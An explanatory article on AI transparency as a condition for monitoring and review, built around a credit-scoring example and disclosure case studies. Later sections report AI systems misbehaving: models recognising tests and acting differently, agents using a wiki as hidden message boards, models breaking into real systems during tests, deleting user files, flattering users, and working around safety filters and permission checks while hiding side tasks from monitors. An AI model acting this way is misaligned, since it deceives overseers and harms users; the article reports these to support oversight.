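# Transparency of AI systems as a condition for monitoring and review, and how it differs from understanding

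## What transparency, monitoring, review and understanding mean

Transparency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that information about it is available to particular people for a particular purpose. The information may concern the data that went into the system, its inner workings, its test results or how an organisation uses its output. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the anti-corruption debates of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when reformers pressed governments and companies for more openness. Transparency is now the most widely cited principle in AI ethics, according to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026).

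People who build, use or examine an AI system can catch its faults only if they can see something of what it does. Seeing what a system does differs from understanding it. In the practical sense that matters for catching faults, understanding a system means being able to predict its behaviour, say what would change it, find the source of a fault and tell where the system will fail. A person can have a lot of information about a system without being able to do any of these things.

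Disclosure means giving information about a system to the public or to a limited group. Opacity is a lack of transparency, whether caused by secrecy, the reader's lack of expertise or the complexity of the system.

### What a trained model is

Most current AI systems contain a trained model, and much of the difficulty in understanding them comes from how that model is made. In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. A bank's programmer might write a line that refuses a loan to anyone whose debts exceed half their income. Anyone who finds that line can read it, object to it and change it.

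A model is a mathematical formula that turns inputs into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. To train one for lending, a developer collects records of past loans, each listing the borrower's details and whether the borrower repaid. The weights start at arbitrary values. A training program feeds in some records, compares the formula's estimates with what happened, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times, until the errors stop shrinking. The formula with its final weights is the trained model.

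The developer chose the data, the type of formula and the measure of error, but nobody wrote a rule about debts or income. If the model gives lower scores to applicants who moved house recently, it does so because that pattern reduced the errors on past loans, and the developer may not know about it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes such systems as setting part of their own programs. People may then be unable to tell which parts of the result they put in themselves, which follow logically from what they put in, and which came from statistics in the training data.

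### Who sees what: a credit scoring example

Suppose a bank buys an automated credit scoring system from a software company. The system reads each loan application and returns a score, and the bank lends to applicants who score above a cut-off. The software company is the developer, which builds the system, and the bank is the deployer, which puts it into operation. A loan officer who works with the scores is a user. The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom the system decides or advises, whether or not they use it. An auditor, regulator, researcher or journalist who had no part in building the system is an outside reviewer.

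| Party | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (software company) | Training data, weights, its own test results | How the bank uses the scores |
| Deployer (bank) | Applications, scores, its own decisions, later repayments, the supplier's documentation | Training data and weights; whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| User (loan officer) | The application, the score, perhaps a few main factors | How the system arrived at the score; how often it errs |
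| Affected person (applicant) | Their own application, the decision, sometimes the main reasons | How much the score counted; how the system treats other people |
| Outside reviewer | Published material; a regulator can often demand more | Weights, records and internal tests, unless someone grants access |

Whether this system is transparent depends on who is asking and what they need to know. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) define a system as transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that it can answer the questions that person legitimately has. Those questions come from the role's rights, duties and practical responsibilities. The researchers developed the idea by examining an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, and found that a question such as why a candidate was rejected concerns a whole process that includes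 more than the model. The same is true of the loan. The software company may be able to explain a score of 540, but only the bank knows why it set the cut-off at 560, and the refused applicant needs both explanations.

The purpose of the information also affects who should get it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) separates three audiences for disclosure about decision-making systems. Loan applicants can use the information to improve their chances, fairly or unfairly. The public can use it to judge whether the system decides well. Competitors can use it to copy the product or build a better one. Because the benefits and harms differ for each audience, Cofone and Strandburg reject the choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A law could, for instance, give a regulator the full design of the scoring system and give applicants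 only the factors that bear on their own case.

Writers disagree about whether transparency includes understanding. Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave the recipient's comprehension out of their framework because no presentation, however clear, can supply an answer that the system does not contain. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) lean towards including it in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*. They draw on David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting, who calls transparency "nominal" rather than "effective" when its audience cannot understand or use the information. Both groups accept that comprehension matters. Using separate terms makes it easier to identify what went wrong, because an applicant who received no reasons needs a different remedy from one who received reasons in unreadable jargon.

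### Monitoring and critical review

Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system in use, to notice when it departs from what people expect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it more broadly as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, of a system that is at least partly in working operation. In the credit example, the bank might compare the defaults its scores predicted each month with those that occurred. If a recession made the scores too generous, the bank would notice the gap widening.

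In a critical review, someone free to disagree examines whether a system and the claims made for it are sound. The bank's monitoring team takes the bank's expectations as given and watches for departures from them. A reviewer can ask whether those expectations were right, for example whether a system that predicts defaults as well as promised refuses too many creditworthy borrowers in one part of town.

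Review also needs institutions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can require the responsible party to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost finds that the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI meets all three. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events, its advisory committees provide a forum for argument, and it can recall a product. Rost gives a lower rating to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Trade-secret claims hide its method, and no structured forum requires its maker or the court system to justify its errors. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, as Rost acknowledges,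 but the contrast rests on documented differences in what the institutions can do.

### From release to action

Information about a fault is useful only if someone releases it, it reaches a person who needs it, that person understands it, someone checks it, and someone acts on it. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

Suppose the software company's tests show that its model underrates self-employed people. The company may keep the result to itself. If it reports the result, the report may stay with the bank's purchasing department and never reach the loan officers. A loan officer who gets the report may not realise that "reduced calibration for irregular income" applies to a self-employed plumber who wants a loan. Another officer may understand the phrase but be unable to check whether the problem is as small as the company reports. An officer who confirms that the problem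 is large may have no authority to override a score.

Scientists met the same difficulty with research data. The Royal Society (2014), Britain's national academy of sciences, endorsed requirements that science ministers and academy presidents had set out the year before: open data must be discoverable, accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. Data are "assessable" if readers can judge their reliability and the competence of the people who produced them. Releasing material in bulk does not usually meet such requirements, according to *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a post on a British government blog written on the Royal Society's behalf. The post put the cost of preparing data properly for scrutiny and reuse at 1 to 10 per cent of research funding.

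A survey by Smith and colleagues provides some evidence on where information about AI gets lost. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers about system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Only 29 per cent of the users knew of system cards or had used one, compared with 73 per cent of the builders and 68 per cent of the policymakers. Users who knew of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, and builders at 80. The gap in awareness is far larger than the gap in rated usefulness, which suggests that for ordinary users much of the information is lost before they start reading. The comparison probably overstates somewhat how useful the cards are to ordinary users, since users who have heard of them are likely to be more technical than those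 who have not. The survey also recruited participants online and through personal networks, so its percentages are less reliable as estimates for the general public.

Action can fail even when the earlier steps have worked. Murray-Rust and colleagues criticise most work on explaining AI in public services for being disconnected from any possibility of making a change, and they count transparency as meaningful only if it supports action. But the steps do not always depend on one another. Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture. Likewise, a bank that sees defaults running at twice the predicted rate can stop using the scores first and look for the cause afterwards.

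### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, and much of the later writing starts from them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical knowledge among those who would examine the system, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. The distinction matters for policy because disclosure removes only the secrecy outright.

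Secrecy is the obstacle to reviewing COMPAS, a statistical model that, in Rost's assessment, any reviewer with the right training could evaluate if the law gave them access. Companies defend secrecy mainly by arguing that they have trade secrets to protect and that people who learn how a system decides may "game" it. For example, a loan applicant might rearrange accounts for a month to get a loan they cannot repay. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both worries can be genuine but argue that companies with something to hide also use them as excuses. They propose starting with the disclosure of information that raises neither worry, namely the system's error rates and the distribution of its decisions across social groups. Strong disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company would have to rebut.

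When people lack technical knowledge, disclosure is necessary but not sufficient. Publishing the scoring system's code does not help an applicant who cannot read code. Education can help, but Larsson and colleagues warn that a policy built on AI literacy may make individual consumers responsible for informing themselves about and scrutinising every system that affects them. It is often more practical to give the information to someone who already has the skill, such as an auditor or a consumer organisation, and let them report in plain language.

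The mismatch with human reasoning remains even after complete disclosure. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell's description of it as a gap between mathematical optimisation in "high-dimensionality", meaning over a great many variables, and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A reviewer who receives every weight in a large scoring model knows each number exactly, but a single weight may not correspond to a reason such as "too much debt", because its contribution depends on the other weights. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* expresses hope that systems with a built-in capacity to explain themselves can ease both the mismatch and the lack of technical knowledge. Brännström and colleagues are more cautious, noting that an explanation method may produce an answer even where the system does not contain one, and that this answer will be an approximation at best.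 Disclosure is still useful, since a bank that cannot follow the model's arithmetic can learn what data it was trained on and how often it is wrong.

Rost adds two forms of opacity outside Burrell's scheme that disclosure also fails to remove. In the first, the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, so the results do not show how it normally behaves. Rost cites research in which leading models recognised evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. In the second, the developer sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, so there is no outside party who could use what is disclosed. Rost offers these as hypotheses drawn from six cases. The second form can apply even to a simple credit model, which will not detect a test but may well have been tested only by its developer.

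### The OECD principle

Official texts often ask for disclosure and understanding in the same breath. A prominent example comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Its Recommendation on AI dates from 2019, and the OECD revised it in May 2024 to take account of generative AI. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who develop or operate AI should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" for four purposes:

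- to give people a broad grasp of what AI systems can and cannot do;
- to make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system;
- to enable those affected by an output to understand it, through plain information about the data, factors or logic behind it, "where feasible and useful";
- to enable those whom an output harms to challenge it.

Under this principle, the refused loan applicant would learn that an automated system scored the application, which factors weighed most and how to contest the result. The principle thus covers most of the steps from releasing information to acting on it. However, the duty to make an individual output understandable applies only where that is feasible and useful, which is a large exception. The OECD's commentary explains that a system simple enough for people to follow may have to use fewer variables, making it less accurate.

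According to the same commentary, transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome and may also be trade secrets. This limit is reasonable for the applicant, who could do little with either, but less reasonable for an outside reviewer, whom none of the four purposes mentions. The bank could satisfy the principle by telling the applicant that high debt was the main factor in the score, but a reviewer checking whether that was true would need access that the principle does not require anyone to give.

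## Why developers and users need disclosure in order to monitor

A fault in an AI system is a difference between what the system does and what someone had reason to expect of it. To notice one, a person needs a statement of the expected behaviour, a record of the actual behaviour, a way to link each entry to the version and settings that produced it, and enough cases to tell a pattern from chance. The developer usually holds some of these and the organisation using the system holds the rest, so neither can monitor the system properly unless they tell each other what they have.

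### What it takes to notice a fault

A software company that sells a credit scoring system to a bank might state that about 5 in 100 borrowers with a score of 600 will default. Without that figure, the bank could compare a month in which 7 in 100 such borrowers default with its past experience, but it could not tell whether the system was broken or the company had designed it to accept more risk.

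Developers can also state expected behaviour in words. OpenAI, which develops the chatbot ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec has a section against sycophancy. Because OpenAI had published the Spec, Adler could show that the flattery broke the company's own standard and was not just a matter of taste.

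The record of an AI system's actual behaviour has to include what happened after the decision. A credit-scoring system produces a score within seconds, but the borrower may default two years later, and only the bank sees the default.

The record also needs to include model versions and settings. Suppose the software company replaces its model in March and the bank lowers its cut-off in April. Defaults then rise among loans made that spring. If the bank's files do not show which model produced each score and which cut-off applied, nobody can say which change was responsible.

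| Monitoring needs | What the software company holds | What the bank holds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour | Test results, known weak spots, intended use | Its lending policy and the losses it will accept |
| Actual behaviour | Test data; live scores only if it runs the system itself | Applications, scores, decisions, repayments |
| Version and settings | Model versions and dates of changes | Cut-off, data feeds, decisions that staff overrode |
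| Enough cases | Cases from many banks, if they share them | Its own cases |

Working alone, the software company could see at most that scores were drifting, but not whether borrowers repaid. The bank could see defaults rise without knowing that the model had changed. With a chatbot, the developer often runs the service and so has both the logs and the version history. The user knows what the question was for and whether the answer was good, which the developer learns only if the user reports it.

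### How many cases are enough

Suppose the scoring system makes the wrong decision in 2 per cent of all cases but in 8 per cent of cases in one group, such as self-employed applicants. Assume for now that every error is eventually discovered.

Suppose a loan officer handles ten applications from the group. At an error rate of 8 per cent, the chance that all ten decisions are right is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 per cent, so the officer has a 57 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. At the normal error rate of 2 per cent, that chance would be 18 per cent. Seeing an error is therefore only weak evidence of a problem. An officer who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the group had the higher rate should raise that to about 26 per cent.

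Suppose that 100 officers each handle ten such applications and the bank pools the results. At the normal rate, it would expect 20 errors among the 1,000 cases, but it finds about 80. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves such a count, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4.4. The result is more than 13 standard deviations above the expected count, so chance is no longer a serious explanation.

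Smaller pools can work too. If the bank collected 100 cases from the group and investigated whenever it found six or more errors, it would detect the 8 per cent rate about 82 times in 100. It would raise a false alarm less than twice in 100 if the true rate were 2 per cent. These figures assume that errors occur independently, but a recession or a corrupted data feed can produce many at once, so a monitoring team would want a wider margin.

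Pooling helps only if the bank also counts the group separately. Suppose the self-employed make up 5 per cent of applicants. Among 1,000 applicants, the 50 self-employed account for 4 errors and the other 950 for 16, which gives the overall rate of 2 per cent. If the self-employed had the same error rate as everyone else, the total would be about 17. A difference of three errors is well within chance, so the bank could not detect the problem from the overall figure. The bank would need 20,000 applications to gather 1,000 from the group. A small bank might wait years for that many, while a software company that serves twenty banks could have them much sooner if the banks shared their results.

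Applicants cannot fill this gap by checking the decisions made about them. The law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) points out that some properties of a rule, such as whether it discriminates, can be seen only by comparing decisions about different people. A plumber who was refused and given a complete account of the decision would still not know how the system treated other plumbers.

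### Applicants who leave no record

In reality, the bank never discovers many of the errors. If it lends to someone who defaults, the loss appears in its accounts. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no repayment record. Suppose that 60 of the 80 errors are wrongful refusals. The repayment data then show only 20 errors, the number the bank expected in total, so the group looks normal.

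More thorough logging would not help, since the people who were refused never had a loan to repay. The problem can also persist after retraining. If the software company retrains the model only on people who received loans, the new model learns nothing about those the old one wrongly refused.

Kroll and colleagues recommend that a system which has learned a rule should keep testing cases that the rule would reject. The bank can do this by lending to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and seeing how many repay. Some will default, which costs the bank money, so it may prefer the cheaper option of having staff review a sample of refusals by hand. That gives a second opinion on each file but no repayment record. The software company needs to know which method the bank uses, because the default rate on approved loans alone doesn't show how many good borrowers its model turns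 away.

### Logs, notices and reports

Monitoring depends on a few kinds of document. One is the log, a file in which a program records its actions as it performs them. Engineers read it to reconstruct what happened. The bank's log might hold the time, the applicant's data, the score and the model version. Kroll and colleagues identify two weaknesses in logs. A log contains only what the programmers thought to record, so if they left out the model version, nobody can reliably add it afterwards. Someone with access can also rewrite a log, so organisations often send sensitive logs to a separate, restricted computer.

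Deployers and users learn from a change notice what the developer altered and when. The bank can then compare loans made before and after the change. The usual weakness is that the developer decides which changes deserve a notice and may skip one that seems minor but turns out to matter a great deal.

User reports contain judgements that logs lack. For example, a user can report that a chatbot's answer was wrong when the log shows only that it was 400 words long. Some users complain every week, so the support staff and engineers who read these reports will notice a new fault only if it produces enough complaints to stand out. Reports are also one-sided, because people seldom complain about an answer that pleased them.

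An incident report describes a known fault. A good one gives the dates, the affected versions and the remedy, so that readers can tell whether the fault affected them. These reports are useful to customers, regulators and other developers, but someone must first learn of the event and decide that it counts as an incident.

Public incident databases share this weakness. The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that one of OpenAI's models deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and classified the event from a press article. This lets the monitor cover many incidents with little effort, but it will miss any fault that no journalist hears about.

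### Two faults that internal tests missed

Two accounts that AI companies published in 2025 show how these documents work in difficult situations. The companies chose what to include, but both accounts contain admissions that the companies had no obvious reason to invent.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

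Before release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the positive results. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

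OpenAI had a written standard and an enormous number of cases, but its trial measured the wrong thing. It recorded whether users approved of the answers, and people tend to approve of flattery, so a larger trial would probably have given a more precise but equally misleading result.

Users were in a worse position. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, and it later admitted that it had put too little information in its release notes. A user who found ChatGPT unusually admiring that weekend could not easily tell whether the product had changed. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the company restored the old version, and compared the two. Such a comparison could reveal a change in the instructions, but OpenAI traced the fault mainly to training, and an outsider could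 not detect changes in training by reading the instructions. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a different difficulty later that year. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the machinery that delivers Claude's answers:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers on 29 August, the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour.
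- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- From about the same date, a fault in the software that prepares the model for its chips sometimes made it discard the most probable next word.

The faults affected different models on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server, while others noticed nothing. The company's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

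Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not see many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The restriction protects users, and most of them would be worse off without it. But Anthropic therefore depends on users to send it examples, and it says these reports helped it isolate the faults.

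Anthropic also had no clear way to match complaints to the changes it had made, though it knew about both. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two. A version label on each answer would have helped only if someone had also recorded which servers handled that answer.

Customers learned the dates of the fault, which had begun on 5 August, only from a notice issued around 9 September and reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Three days later, the company added another model, Opus 3, to the list of those affected (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). A programmer who had relied on Sonnet 4 on 31 August therefore had no notice for more than a week that the day's work should be rechecked.

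### Late disclosure in 2026

Claude Code had further problems in the spring of 2026. Two of them followed changes by Anthropic, which told users about one change but apparently not the other. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March to make it faster, and explained this in a message inside the product. Users could select the higher setting themselves. Most kept the default, but enough users objected that Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

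On 26 March the company made a second change, intended to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. Anthropic's account mentions no notice to users about this change. The company needed more than a week to find the cause, fixed it on 10 April and published its explanation on 23 April. Anthropic could not have warned users about a bug it did not know existed, but notice of the intended change would have given puzzled users a possible cause to investigate, and they could have avoided the fault by starting a new session.

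In another case the company did know. In September 2026 researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company said its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) notes that the outsiders found the posts by searching the open web.

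The incident probably did little harm to the nearly abandoned website. OpenAI's silence about it mattered more for people who could have investigated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, writes that OpenAI left the episode out of what two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, could examine. Mowshowitz is a sharp critic of the company and infers part of the timeline from visits to the wiki by OpenAI computers. If the account is right, the groups judged the behaviour of OpenAI's agents without one of the most relevant examples. Operators of other small websites also had no reason to check their own pages for similar posts.

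Existing reporting rules did not clearly cover the wiki incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that a European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI then wrote its own framework and disclosed six more incidents under it. Some laws now require logs or incident reports, but at the end of November Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

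Piecemeal disclosure can mislead even when each piece is accurate. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. All four companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular, which told them about the problem in late July. They disclosed it separately over seven weeks, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said that the test environment had live internet access by mistake, and that the models had been told they were in a simulation. Much public discussion treated the events as separate escapes by different models. Readers who knew that the companies shared a testing firm would have looked at the test environment first, and other companies that commission such tests could have checked whether theirs had the same defect.

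### Relying on proven accuracy

One objection to demanding too much information about how a system works comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still are not certain why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. Some bioethicists argue that hospitals should treat opaque diagnostic systems the same way. If a system has proved more accurate than the alternatives, choosing a less accurate one because people can follow its reasoning will harm some patients. Relying on persuasive explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

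This is a good argument against requiring an explanation of every output, but it makes disclosure about performance more important. Its proponents want regulators to confine each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. They also want developers to test each system on varied data, compare it with existing care and check it again after deployment. A hospital cannot keep to those limits unless it knows which tasks the tests covered.

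A well-known example shows why an accuracy figure is not enough. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients more accurately than simpler models did. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients. To avoid that mistake, its doctors would need to know that the training data reflected deaths under normal treatment, but they would not need to follow the network's calculations.

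The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a developer can replace a model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while aspirin's composition stays the same. Evidence of accuracy applies only to the version tested, so a deployer who relies on it has to know when the version changes. In lending, even the original evidence is harder to get, because a bank has no repayment record for the applicants it refused unless it runs an experiment, whereas a clinical trial follows patients who did not receive the drug.

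*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but no equally strong case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction also makes sense for monitoring, because a clinician who reviews each recommendation may catch an error that the accuracy figures did not predict. With an autonomous system, monitoring depends entirely on those figures and later outcomes.

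### Proving that rules were followed without publishing them

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing a system's source code is often unnecessary for accountability and never enough by itself. They share the familiar worries about trade secrets, gaming and unreadable code, and add that in machine learning the code shows the training method but not the rule the model learned. Even a reader who understood a published rule could not be sure that an organisation had applied it to a particular case. They propose cryptographic tools that let an organisation prove facts about its decisions while keeping the details secret.

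The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank runs its scoring model through a mathematical procedure that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the model from the string. If the bank later reveals the model and a matching key to a court, the court can confirm that it is the same model the bank ran through the procedure, because the bank could not feasibly find a different model that fits the string.

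For each application, the bank publishes commitments to the scoring model, the applicant's data and the decision. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that applying the model to the data gives the decision and reveals nothing else. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the applicant's finances. If every decision refers to the same model commitment, the public also knows that the bank used one model for everyone and fixed it before the applications arrived. Rewriting the log would be detectable too, because an altered record would no longer match its commitment.

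The same tools can prove some properties of the rule itself, for instance that an applicant's score would have been the same if their gender had been different. Kroll and colleagues therefore make a strong case that oversight does not require publishing the model.

Their main guarantee, which they call procedural regularity, is that the bank applied an announced rule consistently. They say explicitly that a consistent rule may still be a bad one. In the credit example, the system could apply the same model correctly to all 1,000 self-employed applicants, with every proof valid, and still make 80 wrong decisions. In principle the bank could also prove that the error rate in its committed records stayed below a stated limit, but the calculation would use only the outcomes the bank had recorded, and it has none for the applicants it refused. Someone also has to decide which property is worth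 proving, which requires knowing what the system is supposed to achieve.

### Disclosures that monitoring cannot do without

These objections show that monitors do not need some kinds of disclosure. A bank can notice that a scoring system is failing without its source code, its weights or an explanation of each score. This material becomes useful once the bank wants to find the cause, and an outside reviewer may need it to test the developer's claims.

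The software company has to tell the bank what the system is for, what error rate to expect for each important group, and what data support those figures. It also has to label each score with the model version and give notice before it changes the model, even if it considers the change minor. When it discovers a fault, it has to tell the bank promptly which dates and versions are affected, even if it does not yet know the cause.

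In return, the company needs the bank's results, sorted by version and by group, and an account of how the bank checks its refusals. It also needs the complaints of loan officers and applicants, since users noticed faults in both GPT-4o and Claude that internal tests had missed. None of this has to be public. Banks can share totals without names, and a developer can privately warn the organisations at risk before publishing a security flaw that attackers could use.

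People outside the bank and the company need less information, but they need it in time to act. If the company finds that one version of its model wrongly refused self-employed applicants for six weeks, the bank can write to those people and offer to reconsider their applications, provided its records show which version scored them.

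## What developers publish and what the law requires

Most of what outsiders know about an AI model comes from its developer's system cards and their shorter forerunners, model cards. Companies wrote both voluntarily for years, but laws in the European Union and several US states now require some of the same information.

### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every released model to come with a short document stating its intended use, the data behind it and its test results, with particular emphasis on results for separate groups of people. Their two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that rates the toxicity of online comments.

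This format would suit the bank's credit scoring system. In two or three pages, the software company could state that the model estimates the risk of default on personal loans, that nobody should use it for mortgages, and that it is wrong in 2 per cent of cases overall but 8 per cent among the self-employed.

A chatbot is harder to document because people use it for almost anything, including things its developer wants to prevent. Developers responded by testing more abilities and more kinds of misuse, which made their model cards longer. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, covers 28 cards from nine developers for models released between April 2025 and September 2026. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long.

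Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is 210 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser restrictions in fields such as biology, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. The card has 49 pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), 40 on capabilities, 31 on catastrophic risks and 27 on the model's possible welfare. It describes the training data in less than a page.

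To gather this material, Anthropic says it tests several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training. One version, called "helpful-only", lacks the usual safeguards so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Anthropic's staff run most of the tests, and outside specialists run others. The company compares the results with risk thresholds in its own policies, decides which safeguards to apply and publishes the card alongside the model.

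A card can change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June and added a list of corrections two days later. Several charts had used the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The dated list is good practice because it shows readers who saved the first version which parts to discard.

### What a reader can check in one card

The September card contains claims that a member of the public could test and others that only Anthropic can.

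| Claim in the card | Who could check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 beats its predecessor on most capability tests | Anyone with access to both models, technical skill and a budget | Run the publicly available tests on both |
| Rival models achieved the scores shown | Any reader, in most cases | Look up the rivals' published results |
| The company's web crawler obeys website owners' instructions | Each owner, for their own site | Compare the instructions with the server's logs |
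| Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them | The experts, or a reviewer with their records | Compare the ratings with the sessions |
| The model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses | Someone with access to Anthropic's logs and monitoring system | Recount, and test what the monitor misses |
| The training data mix public, private and synthetic material | Someone with access to the data | Inspect the data |

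Readers can only partly check even the claims about capabilities. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos and others on Fable, but a reader with an ordinary account can use only Fable, whose safeguards may block the questions in a biology test. Several of the biology scores come from an early helpful-only snapshot that the public cannot use.

The claim about workarounds covers cases in which the model got past safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started other AI agents with those checks turned off. Anthropic found them by monitoring its own internal use of the model. A rate below 0.01 per cent could still mean up to 1,000 cases in 10 million responses, and it counts only the cases the monitor caught. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it treats as weak evidence that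 the model may be harder to monitor. Readers therefore have reason to treat the rate as a minimum, but they cannot work out how much higher the true rate is.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* makes a similar claim. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. With a sample that large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But outsiders do not have access to the tasks or the system that raised the flags, so they cannot tell whether Astra misbehaved less or the system missed more of its misbehaviour.

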